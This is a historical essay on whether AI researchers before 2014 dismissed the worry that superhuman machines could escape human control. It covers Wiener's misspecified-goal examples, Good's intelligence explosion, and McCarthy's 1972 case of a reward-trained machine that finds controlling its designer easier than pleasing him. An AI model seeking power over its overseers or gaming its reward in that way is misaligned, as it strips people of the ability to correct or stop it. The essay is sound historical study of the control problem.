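# Mainstream AI researchers' dismissal of control concerns before 2014

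## The concern, the field and the question

The control concern is the worry that machines more capable than people might act against human interests and be hard to correct or stop. It is older than the term "artificial intelligence" (AI), which researchers began to use around the time of a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By then Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the theoretical groundwork for computers, had written that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and by 1965 most of the argument was in print.

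According to a familiar account, most AI researchers over the following half-century, until about 2014, dismissed the danger of losing control of very intelligent machines as speculative or unfounded. That may be true, but it is a claim about the beliefs of a whole profession, and most of its members left no recorded view on the subject. Testing the claim first requires establishing what concerns there were to dismiss.

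### The concern by 1965

*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) is mostly about how to build a thinking machine. Turing proposed starting with a simple machine and having a schoolmaster without detailed knowledge of its inner workings teach it, using two keys that stood for pleasure and pain. The machine would keep indexes of its past choices and their results, and late in its education it would probably work out for itself how to choose when the indications conflicted. Turing discussed the consequences only in the last paragraph, where he assumed that such machines were a real possibility. He thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872, whose inhabitants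 have destroyed their machines for fear of being ruled by them.

Turing did not argue there that machine control would be bad, and he suggested no remedy. He said a little more in *Can digital computers think?* (Turing, 1951), a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May that year. He said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at the right moments, the species would still feel humbled. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes him as saying that the new danger "can give us anxiety".

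Turing did not explain how a machine that people had built and switched on could act against them. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) offered an explanation. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He disputed the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what someone put into it, from which people concluded that they could always step in and change its course. His counterexample was existing checkers programs that went back over past games, adjusted the weight they gave to each feature of a position, and could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play.

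Wiener granted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but argued that a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out what it was doing, when criticism is no longer of use. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot sense his body's position. An off switch likewise gives little protection if the operator lacks the information to know when to press it.

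Wiener thought the danger came both from machines' speed and from their carrying out instructions literally. If a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, he wrote, its owner may be bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine for nuclear war would have to be trained on a war game, since there is no other way to train it, and if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. He therefore warned, in the sentence that later writers on the subject quote most, that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

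Wiener said that his bottle factory example does not require a machine cleverer than its owner. In a separate passage, he compared cleverer machines to slaves. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, he argued, but complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. He thought that the outcome Butler foresaw came nearer as machines came to operate at a higher level. A reader could accept the factory example and still find the slavery comparison fanciful.

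I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker who had worked with Turing, added the idea of runaway growth. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ..." (the blog post flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints the key paragraph). He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first step, that the machine could design a better one, is close to true by definition. But the definition does not imply that each generation will improve on the last by enough, and fast enough,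 to make an explosion, and Good did not argue for this.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is strange because it relies on the machine to explain how to control it. Good (1959) had been blunter in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, writing that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

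Good also found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction. He had some basis for saying so, since he had given talks on the material at two technical meetings, in October 1962 and January 1963. He did not report that people had an answer to the point.

The two men also disagreed about how quickly to proceed. Good wanted the machine built early, while Wiener ended his article by warning that it was naive to assume that the faster people rushed to use their new powers, the better.

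### Five claims

So "the control concern" is a bundle. Anyone who wants researchers to work on it is asking them to accept roughly the following:

1. Machines far more capable than people are possible.
2. They may come soon.
3. They would be dangerous.
4. Something can be done about the danger.
5. It should be done now.

These come apart. A researcher who denies any one of them has a reason, or at least an excuse, to get on with other work, and from the outside all five denials look the same. (The claim about timing is the loosest of them. Someone might think the machines are a century away and still want an early start.)

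People disputed separate parts of the concern. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, denied that machine intelligence was possible. He argued in 1961 that it was incompatible with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Turing had answered this argument ten years earlier by proposing machines that, like mathematicians, sometimes make mistakes. Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at MIT, placed the danger in the user rather than the machine. He told a magazine in 1964 that a computer could be dangerous in irresponsible hands, just as a knife could. He was also fairly confident that something could be done, saying that nobody could stop the technology, any more than a river, but that people could build dams.

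The denial about timing is the hardest for a historian to deal with, as Wiener's own answers show. The same issue of U.S. News & World Report carried an interview with him, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*. Asked whether there was any danger of computers getting the upper hand over men, Wiener said there definitely was, unless people took a realistic attitude. He called programming nuclear war games by artificial criteria of success highly dangerous, and repeated his warning that people must make sure their criterion for winning is what they really want. But when asked whether machines might come to learn more than man, he replied, "Certainly not now and certainly not for a long time, if ever." He also said that talk of thinking robots taking over the earth was science fiction, unless people got the idea of leaving everything to the machine.

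Wiener said that there was a danger, and he had set it out in *Science* four years before. He denied that the machines were coming soon, and had doubts about whether they would come at all. But a table of expert opinions with room for one line per expert would list him as dismissing the danger, because his quotable answers are "Not for a long time, if ever" and "it is science fiction."

### Rejection, postponement and silence

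This report uses three terms to distinguish the cases. Rejection means that someone considered the concern and judged it mistaken or very improbable. The people Wiener was arguing against in 1960 fit this definition, if they had thought about the concern at all, because they based their conclusion on the premise that machines only do what people put into them. But Wiener attributed this attitude to "the man in the street", so his complaint is not evidence about AI researchers.

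Postponement means granting that the concern may be real but holding that nothing useful can be done about it yet. A researcher might say that control will matter once machines approach human ability, but that until then nobody knows what sort of machine they would be trying to control. That researcher accepts that such machines are possible and may also accept that they would be dangerous.

Silence means leaving no recorded view. It is the easiest of the three to misread, because a writer who wants to show that the field dismissed the concern can count silent researchers as dismissive, while one who wants to show the opposite can leave them out. Muehlhauser (2016), who read histories of AI and old forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, had the same difficulty with the narrower question of timing. The vast majority of early AI publications contain no estimate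 of how fast progress would be. He thought it possible that most early researchers were more doubtful than the famous optimists but had less motive to write. Silence about control is likewise poor evidence of what researchers thought about it.

### Whose opinion, and in what climate

A mainstream AI researcher here means someone at a university or in an industrial laboratory who publishes in the field's main venues, such as the journal *Artificial Intelligence* or the large AI and machine-learning conferences. The definition excludes philosophers, novelists and the futurists who discussed transhumanism (the movement that favours using technology to go beyond human biological limits) on mailing lists in the 1990s. It fits the early authors badly, since Turing died in 1954, Wiener worked in cybernetics, a neighbouring discipline, and Good made his career in statistics.

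Leaving out the futurists matters because their statements are easier to find. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, collected 65 published forecasts of human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as a typical person. Muehlhauser traced 18 of these forecasts to the futurists' tight-knit circle. He suggested that people with contacts in machine learning might have found a fairly different set.

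The field's history also made mainstream researchers careful about what they said in public. It had been through AI winters, periods in which funding and confidence fell after promises had failed. Histories often date the first to about 1973, when the US defence research agency DARPA reduced its funding for AI and a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research in all but two universities. The dating is disputed; Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which Drew McDermott and other senior researchers warned that the excitement over expert systems (programs built on the rules a human specialist uses) could end in disaster. The market for those systems collapsed a few years later.

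As Muehlhauser reads the record, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, in part because they had learned from the failure of early predictions. McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been on the border of respectability and "therefore on the border of crackpottery". In that climate, a researcher could have had reasons largely unrelated to safety for avoiding the subject of superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. This is an inference about motives, which will have varied from person to person.

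### Why 2014

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Brundage (2015), reviewing it in the journal *Futures*, divides the book into paths to superintelligent machines, their dangers, and strategies for dealing with those dangers. The same year, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, warned in a newspaper article against dismissing highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction. From then on, researchers who gave an opinion on the subject were usually responding to Bostrom.

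Yorick Wilks, a veteran of research on computers and language, is a good example. In a 2019 lecture, he credited the book with reviving the notion of superintelligence, then criticised that notion. He saw no reason why such a machine should have fixed goals or why there should be only one, and he thought it might as easily revere its human creators as destroy them. These are reasoned rejections, but they respond to a book published in 2014, so they cannot show what Wilks or anyone else thought of Wiener's argument in 1985.

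Researchers' later recollections are not a reliable substitute for records from the time. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. In an interview that appeared in 1997, he recalled sharing the "realism" of his colleague John McCarthy, who estimated that it would take four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser searched for that estimate and found no version of it from McCarthy before 1977 and no sign that Minsky endorsed it before 1981. Minsky may well have remembered correctly, but the interview alone can't establish that. This report therefore uses sources from before 2014 as evidence of opinion in that period, and later sources only for comparison.

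There are three competing readings of that earlier record, and they may apply to different people. Researchers may have considered the concern and rejected it on its merits, as Arthur Samuel of IBM did in a 1960 reply to Wiener. They may have seen a real problem but put it off because they thought nothing useful could be done about it yet. Or the concern may have developed within AI research, among people trying to work out how machines could think, in which case it is wrong to describe it as a warning from outsiders that the profession ignored.

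## The view that researchers rejected the concern on its merits

Arthur Samuel provides the best evidence for this view. He read Wiener's article, disagreed with it, and answered it four months later in the same journal. He had also written a checkers program that learned, the kind of program Wiener used as evidence. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a survey of AI research for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) placed Samuel close to the centre of the field, between optimists such as Marvin Minsky and people who thought no machine would ever form concepts.

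### Samuel's answer to Wiener

Samuel's reply, which he called a refutation, came out in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the central passage, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A machine has no will. It "is not a genie", Samuel wrote, and "does not work by magic".
2. Nothing comes out of it that nobody put in, apart from the odd malfunction.
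3. If it seems to have intentions, they are the programmer's, or else subsidiary intentions that it derives from the programmer's by following the programmer's rules.
4. It can do nothing further until someone has instructed it how to proceed.
5. To deny this is to believe in magic, or to believe that human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

The last step persuades only readers who find both options absurd, and some of Samuel's most eminent colleagues did not. Burck reported in 1964 that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, held that people are no more and no less determinate than computers. In their view, genes program people at birth, and people's talents then depend on what they make of life's inputs. Newell and Simon could therefore accept Samuel's second option. Burck does not report that this made them worry about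 control, but it does mean that researchers in the field did not all share the premises of Samuel's argument from the will.

Wiener's argument requires only a machine that learns and a badly stated purpose, so it does not depend on the machine having a will. Samuel gave his checkers program one routine for remembering past positions and how they had turned out, and another for improving how it evaluated positions. He chose the goal of winning and wrote the rule for improvement, but he did not choose the evaluations the program ended up with. He presumably could not have chosen such good ones, since the program came to beat him consistently.

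In Samuel's terms, those appraisals are subsidiary intentions. They did no harm because he wanted the program to win at checkers. The machine that ruins the owner of Wiener's bottle factory also has only subsidiary intentions, all derived from the instruction to maximise productivity. The subtitle of Wiener's article contains a warning about "unforeseen strategies", and a machine can develop such strategies without having a will of its own.

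At the second step, the two men are addressing different questions. Whatever a program does follows from its instructions and data, much as theorems follow from axioms, but the programmer may not know the result in advance. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw wrote a program that proved theorems from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, and at least once it found a shorter and more elegant proof than the one in the book. They had supplied everything the program used, yet they hadn't known it would find that proof. Samuel showed that machines only do what follows from their programs, but to reassure anyone he needed the stronger claim that programmers can tell what will follow.

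Samuel attributed his program's victories to its infallible memory, its accuracy and its speed, which let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He meant this to make the machine seem less impressive, but speed was much of what worried Wiener about the off switch, so the description fits Wiener's case rather well.

Ulric Neisser, a psychologist who worked on pattern recognition at MIT, started from a premise close to Samuel's but reached the opposite conclusion. He told Burck that computer intelligence "has no emotional basis, and is shallowly motivated", so he would not trust it with social, military or moral decisions. People expect a human decision maker to do the right thing in unforeseen circumstances, whereas a computer could deal only with situations its programmer had anticipated.

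By 1964 Samuel also had a better argument, that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of intelligence, "or at least of understanding", than the machine will have. He expected programs to one day rewrite their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. Every advance in the machine would therefore require an advance in human understanding, and he expected control to grow with understanding. The argument applies directly to the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Samuel made it a year before Good's article came out.

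Samuel allowed one apparent exception. People might copy the brain's network of cells without understanding it, and in theory the result could act independently of them. He clearly rejected this possibility, putting the chance at about that of every American having a coronary on the same night.

(Burck adds an estimate, from unnamed others, that duplicating the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion. By the article's own figures, 10 billion cells at 5 cents and about 100 connections per cell at 1 cent, the bill comes to roughly $10 billion. Neither Burck nor his editors seem to have done the sum.)

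David Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, had warned in *Science* that military systems might react too fast for the people nominally in charge. They wanted people to work out what they wanted from machines before letting the machines act on human affairs. According to Burck, other computer people complained wryly that Johnson and Kobler assumed computer owners were "vastly stupid" or bent on self-destruction. These critics denied the danger because they trusted the owners to take care, but Burck names none of them, so they may have been few.

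### Samuel in 1962 and 1981

Samuel did not soften his view in later years. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) began an abstract for social scientists by calling AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nineteen years later, the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a calmer paper that Wiener wrote in about 1952. Stanford's computer archive preserves the covering letter of 4 March 1981 and several drafts. Samuel (1981) told Masani he had found it "very difficult" to differ so much with Wiener and still write a satisfactory review.

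Samuel criticized Wiener harshly in the drafts. He called the early paper level-headed but wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He found it ironic that Wiener had died too soon to see his fears prove "largely unjustified", and he accused those who shared Wiener's outlook of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

By this time Samuel had less reason than before to think capable machines were remote. He listed a million-fold speed advantage over the brain, a million-fold reduction in component size then under way, and much greater reliability, and he expected computers to enter many of the domains that Wiener had thought closed to them. Yet he did not think machines were any more dangerous than he had before. If he had dismissed the danger only because capable machines were far off, one would expect his concern to have grown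 as he came to expect more of them.

In the early paper, Wiener had written that the machine's dangers came from no independent will and were merely those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", a conclusion Samuel declared still valid. Yet Wiener's 1960 warning was about a machine that faithfully embodies a human mistake. The two men may have disagreed less about what could go wrong than about how much it mattered and whom to blame.

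The judgment "largely unjustified" was also about computers up to 1981. Their record is fair evidence against a general fear of automation, but weak evidence about machines more capable than people, since nobody had built any.

### Kurzweil as the target

Samuel was answering Wiener. Much of the published scepticism of the 2000s was answering Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* forecast a sudden transformation through machine intelligence by 2045 and looked forward to it. (Andrew Ng's and Yann LeCun's well-known remarks date from 2014 or later, as does the philosopher David Thorstad's case of 2024 against the singularity hypothesis, so none of them is evidence for this period.)

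Kurzweil put his case to senior AI researchers on 15 July 2006, in a talk to fellows of AAAI, the field's main American society. According to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006) in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, he told them they could be confident that within 25 years AI would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. He also recommended using mathematical models of technology trends to time inventions.

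Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, objected in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011 that a trend in hardware doesn't show when anyone will write the software. AI Impacts sets out his argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. On this argument, human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and to get the software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create an equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of the science, which researchers had only begun. In 1981, Samuel had similarly listed what remained to be done besides building smaller and faster devices: understanding the tasks, writing the programs, and gathering the equivalent of a lifetime's experience in a form that computers could read.

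Allen's argument is a good objection to Kurzweil's date, but it is only an argument that the machines won't come soon. A reader could accept all of it and remain as worried as Wiener, who did not expect them soon either. Allen was also not an AI researcher, so his article is evidence of which arguments were in circulation, but not of who in the field accepted them.

The same goes for much of the special issue on the singularity that the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published in June 2008. Its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, says that the editors mostly sought contributors who had not publicly embraced or rejected the idea. Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist, wrote about the future of machine intelligence, while others covered consciousness, economics and nanotechnology. The introduction, abridged in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), mockingly calls the singularity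 "the rapture of the geeks", and the announcement in Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008) criticizes "too much fixation on death avoidance". This criticism of people who hope to live forever hardly applies to people who fear losing control of a machine.

The bluntest rejection in the issue came from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) ran under a subheading that called the story of the singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". Nordmann objected to extrapolating exponential technological growth to its logical conclusion, and the conclusions he listed were mostly promises, such as tiny robots that repair the body from inside the bloodstream. He, too, was disputing the speed of progress and Kurzweil's hopes for it.

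One could also reject Kurzweil's hopes because the future he predicted looked terrible. In June 2008 Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* summarised an interview with Hofstadter, who had run an AI laboratory at Indiana University. He said he would rather live where computers were "still very very stupid", and that if Kurzweil's ideas came true, they would "spell the end of human life". He may have meant human life as people know it rather than extinction. Either way, a count of people who disliked the singularity would include both him and Nordmann, though their views on its danger have little in common.

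### Self-improvement that runs out

Drew McDermott, who had warned his colleagues in 1984 about overexcitement, criticised Kurzweil in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. In *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI*, McDermott (2006) did so partly by attacking the idea that AI could reach a singularity by repeatedly improving itself. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied in the same journal the next year. In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, Goertzel (2007) judged McDermott's arguments inadequate, praised Kurzweil's account of how AI might arrive by copying the brain, and proposed a different route through AI systems that operate in virtual worlds and are not very like people.

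The field's leading journal covered the subject twice in two years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody respectable would discuss it. However, the subject was Kurzweil's forecast. Someone who expects self-improvement to stall has a reason to doubt Good's intelligence explosion, but that reason does not address whether a machine only somewhat more capable than people would be safe.

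McDermott returned to self-improvement in 2012, this time against a more careful opponent. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) had published an argument for the singularity in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, after receiving comments from McDermott and others. The argument has three steps. The first is that human-level AI will exist within centuries. The second is that, if it does, AI above human level will follow within decades. The third is that, if that happens, AI as far above the cleverest people as people are above mice will follow, again within decades. Each step assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a catastrophe or a decision to stop. Chalmers laid out the steps so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which one was wrong.

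McDermott (2012), in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, rejected the last. He pointed out that the total of a series of improvements approaches a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the one before. If the first generation gains 10 units and every later gain is half the previous one, the total never exceeds 20. This only happens if the gains shrink fast enough. If the *n*th gain is 10/*n*, giving 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on, the total grows without limit, though very slowly.

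In *The Singularity*, a joint reply to his commentators, Chalmers (2012) objected that his definitions already ruled out McDermott's series because they required every generation to improve on the last by at least some fixed positive amount. After *n* generations the total gain is at least *n* times that amount, so it grows without limit. This answers the formal objection, but someone still has to show that the gains stay that large. Chalmers relied on the proportionality thesis, which holds that, among systems of a certain kind, an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. He admitted that his case might depend on this thesis and was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on it.

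A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley illustrated this gap with a parody. The teacher defined a superteacher as one who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" should follow. Nobody expects this to happen, because a teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains set a limit. Chalmers noted that designing machines may differ from teaching in these respects. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone is not enough to establish the conclusion.

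On this question, the sceptics had a serious case that their opponents had not answered by 2013. That case supports the first reading less than it seems to, because McDermott conceded a good deal. He accepted that there might be hundreds of machines above human level, and said it would be surprising if the least intelligence needed for civilisation were also the greatest possible. Chalmers replied that hundreds of such machines, running fast enough to match the five years of the Manhattan Project in a second, would come close to a singularity anyway. The control concern requires even less, because people might be unable to reliably correct machines well below McDermott's limit.

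### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Another objection is that intelligence cannot undergo runaway growth because it is not a single quantity. Neisser made points in 1964 that could support this objection. He said that human thought grows with the organism, cannot be separated from feeling, and serves many motives at once, none of which was true of any existing or proposed program. In the symposium on Chalmers's article, the philosopher Daniel Dennett came closest to stating the objection outright, arguing that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn denied that intelligence is just information-processing. Greenfield stressed understanding, Heylighen stressed embodiment, and Nunn stressed culture.

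Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure still captures something people care about, and that engineers could give an AI a body and a culture if it needed them. The control concern does not depend on such a measure, because Wiener's factory machine only has to pursue its goal faster than its owner notices the mistake. Proving that "superintelligence" has no exact meaning would weaken Good's definition and the forecasts that plot intelligence on a rising curve, but Wiener used neither. None of the four people who made the critics' case in 2012 was an AI researcher by Chalmers's count.

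### Who the sceptics were

Chalmers counted eight AI researchers among the contributors to the 26 commentaries. By his classification, only McDermott and Igor Aleksander were wholehearted sceptics. Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Kurzweil endorsed the singularity as likely, and Goertzel, Murray Shanahan and Roman Yampolskiy were sympathetic or leaned that way. The AI researchers were, if anything, keener than the other contributors, since six of the eight were favourable to some degree, compared with nine of the other 18 commentaries.

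Given this tally, the symposium is not evidence that AI researchers rejected even the possibility of a singularity. The tally is not a representative poll, though, because people who had already written about the singularity were more likely to be in the symposium. Kurzweil's presence alone shows that the contributors were far from a random sample. Calling a singularity likely is also different from calling it dangerous.

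Aleksander argued from the state of existing AI that the goal was far off. He also argued that designing something more intelligent than a person would first require complete knowledge of oneself, a point similar to one Samuel made in 1964. Chalmers answered that copying a brain would require little theory, and that machine learning and artificial evolution might reach intelligence in a way quite unlike the human one. He also complained that Aleksander had not really engaged with his argument. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who also worked in AI, did engage with it, and denied that machines could reach human level at all. He held that people can compute things no ordinary computer can, and that ordinary computers could never create a machine that does so. Chalmers saw little reason to believe the first claim. He answered the second by saying that ordinary computers might be capable of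 every level of intelligence from a mouse's to Einstein's, and of levels well above Einstein's.

All of these arguments concern whether the machines will exist. Arguments that they would exist and do no harm are much harder to find. Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher at the University of Michigan, offered one in a web essay, *What about the Singularity?*, but its date is uncertain, so it cannot count for much here. He imagined a human-level AI that runs a million times faster than a person and is left alone in the laboratory for a 72-hour weekend. The machine would experience the weekend as more than 8,200 years, and Kuipers thought it would most likely go mad from boredom. He wrote that this was why he didn't worry very much. He added that if it found ways to keep itself amused, by Monday it would be somewhere people could not imagine.

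McDermott also thought it was a bad idea to spend much time on the singularity, and that environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war mattered more. Someone could believe this without having any opinion on whether superintelligent machines would be dangerous. Chalmers replied that there are enough people to think about several things at once, and that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred of them think hard about it now. He granted that their work might not improve the outcome, but said nobody could judge that without first doing a good bit of the thinking.

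## The view that researchers saw the problem and postponed it

In June 1972 ten men, most of whom worked in AI, met for five days beside Lake Como to discuss what their machines might do to people. Their discussion was something like the thinking that Chalmers asked for forty years later. They listed dangers, including losing control of systems too complex to understand, and signed a conclusion that proposed no action.

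Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructed the meeting from the papers of its organiser, Donald Michie, and of its host, the Rockefeller Foundation. Her findings are the best evidence that some researchers saw the control concern and postponed it. One of them, John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, justified doing so in a letter and a memorandum.

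### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

Michie had been a codebreaker with Good during the war, and then a geneticist. By 1972 he directed the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at Edinburgh University, which he had helped to found. In April 1971, while he was still negotiating with the foundation, he planned a meeting entirely about threats, such as lost jobs, damage to people's intellectual self-image and military dangers. He first titled it "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker".

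He invited mostly friends and colleagues. Besides himself and McCarthy, the participants were Cordell Green of Stanford, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse, Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will of IBM, Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric, and Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, who came as a layman. William Olson, who ran the villa, thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

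Michie included Good's 1965 article arguing for an intelligence explosion in the conference papers, but left out Wiener's 1960 article. On the first and last days, he gave participants the same questionnaire about when machines would match adult human intelligence and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". The agenda therefore included the full control concern as well as the more ordinary effects of computers.

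Green's outline of the discussion lists these dangers:

- people losing their freedom as they hand decisions over to machines
- "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems"
- autonomous networks that run cities and disregard human values
- help for "political megalomaniacs"
- democratic tyranny, through better ways to detect, persuade and coerce people
- cut-throat competition between countries over machine intelligence

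The last three are about what people would do with the machines, or to one another in the rush to build them. Only the first three come close to the control concern, and even those may not depend on machines being more capable than people.

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature*, described how people could lose control of computer systems. He expected computer networks to end up running a city's telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police and banks. Engineers would build most of this with ordinary computing, but the networks would probably also adopt planning and decision-making methods from AI work on robots for space and the oceans. City dwellers could then come to depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled. Michie suggested auditing programs, developing programs that understand other programs, and having programs teach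 people how to use intelligent systems.

Nothing in this story is smarter than a person. The city dwellers are in much the same position as Wiener's operator with his off switch. Michie also disagreed with Samuel's premise for dismissing Wiener. He wrote in the same article that the success of Samuel's own checkers program had helped to discredit the cruder versions of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in".

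The group sent the foundation a signed joint conclusion acknowledging that computer science and automation were having increasingly important social consequences. But the group said machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and it did not commit to further work. Michie was more hopeful in *Nature*, where he called the outline an early stage of a study that would take several years. He expected technical progress in the meantime to give such studies a firmer basis.

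Michie's colleagues did not share his enthusiasm. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same working party, although Balfour had warned him that there "seemed rather little support" for one. He tried to hold another conference on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time to find the money and the participants. In 1977 he raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad. Sometime before 1984 he also proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh covering it. As the AI researchers lost interest, he turned to others, including Michael Hurst, an Oxford historian, and the Labour politician Shirley Williams.

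This makes the group's postponement look a little like indifference. People who postpone a question usually have some idea of what would make them return to it, but these participants don't seem to have agreed on anything like that. In their defence, machines were not obviously much closer to human ability in 1976 than in 1972, so by their own reasoning it was still too early.

AI researchers continued to discuss the wider subject of AI's social impact. *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973) reports that IJCAI-73, the international AI conference held that August, had three sessions on funding, applications and impact. Sessions on such broad topics could have left out the concern about control altogether.

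### What McCarthy wrote

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and historian of AI, wrote in a 2016 book that McCarthy had refused to attend the Serbelloni meeting because he thought it too soon to speculate. Powell, citing the Rockefeller Foundation's conference document, says that this is wrong and that McCarthy attended as an expert speaker. Yet Powell also quotes McCarthy as saying that it was "too early to speculate", and her source is the same page of Boden's book. The phrase that best sums up his supposed attitude therefore comes from an account that was wrong about whether he attended.

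McCarthy's letter to Michie of 21 April 1972 is better evidence. (Powell places him at MIT, but the letterhead is Stanford's.) McCarthy set out the position he would take at the meeting in eleven numbered points, and ended by doubting that it would be much use: "We may just waste each other's time." Someone might have remembered the letter as a refusal, though nothing shows that this happened.

McCarthy speculated a good deal. He began by saying that people could probably make computer programs more intelligent than humans in every way. He did not know how long this would take, because researchers had not made some of the fundamental discoveries and had probably not identified the fundamental problems. He thought it might need a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's, and might take anywhere from five to five hundred years.

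He did not expect robots and people to live as equals, since a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computer. This is a simpler route past human ability than Good's, because the machine needs only a faster computer and doesn't have to redesign itself.

McCarthy was mostly reassuring about the dangers of such machines. He thought robots were unlikely to develop human-like goals of freedom or power, because programmers would have to deliberately simulate the complexity of human motives. He thought it would be easier and better to have machines tell people how to achieve their goals subject to constraints. He expected that people could devise adequate safeguards, and that AI would help them understand the consequences of different policies much better. The largest unknown for him was what would happen to human motivation once people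 had full knowledge of the universe and power limited only by physical law.

He then made a large exception. He wrote that much depended on whether people arrived at AI by understanding intelligence and writing programs accordingly, the approach he favoured and thought most likely to succeed. The alternative was a system that improves itself in ways its builders don't understand, which he thought could be dangerous without precautions. In his example, a machine programmed to induce its designer to press a reward button may find that controlling the designer is easier than "catering to his whims".

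Here McCarthy, a founder of the field, states the control concern in about two sentences. He saw that a machine taught by reward, like Turing's, might act against its teacher.

The example also undermines what he had written a few lines earlier about robots and power. The machine's goal is to have the button pressed, and power over the designer is a means to that goal, so a machine can come to seek power even if nobody deliberately tries to simulate human motives. McCarthy seems to have thought that only self-improving systems posed this hazard. But a program that works out how to achieve goals subject to constraints also searches for means, and its users are safe only if somebody has thought of all the constraints that matter, which Wiener's factory owner had failed to do.

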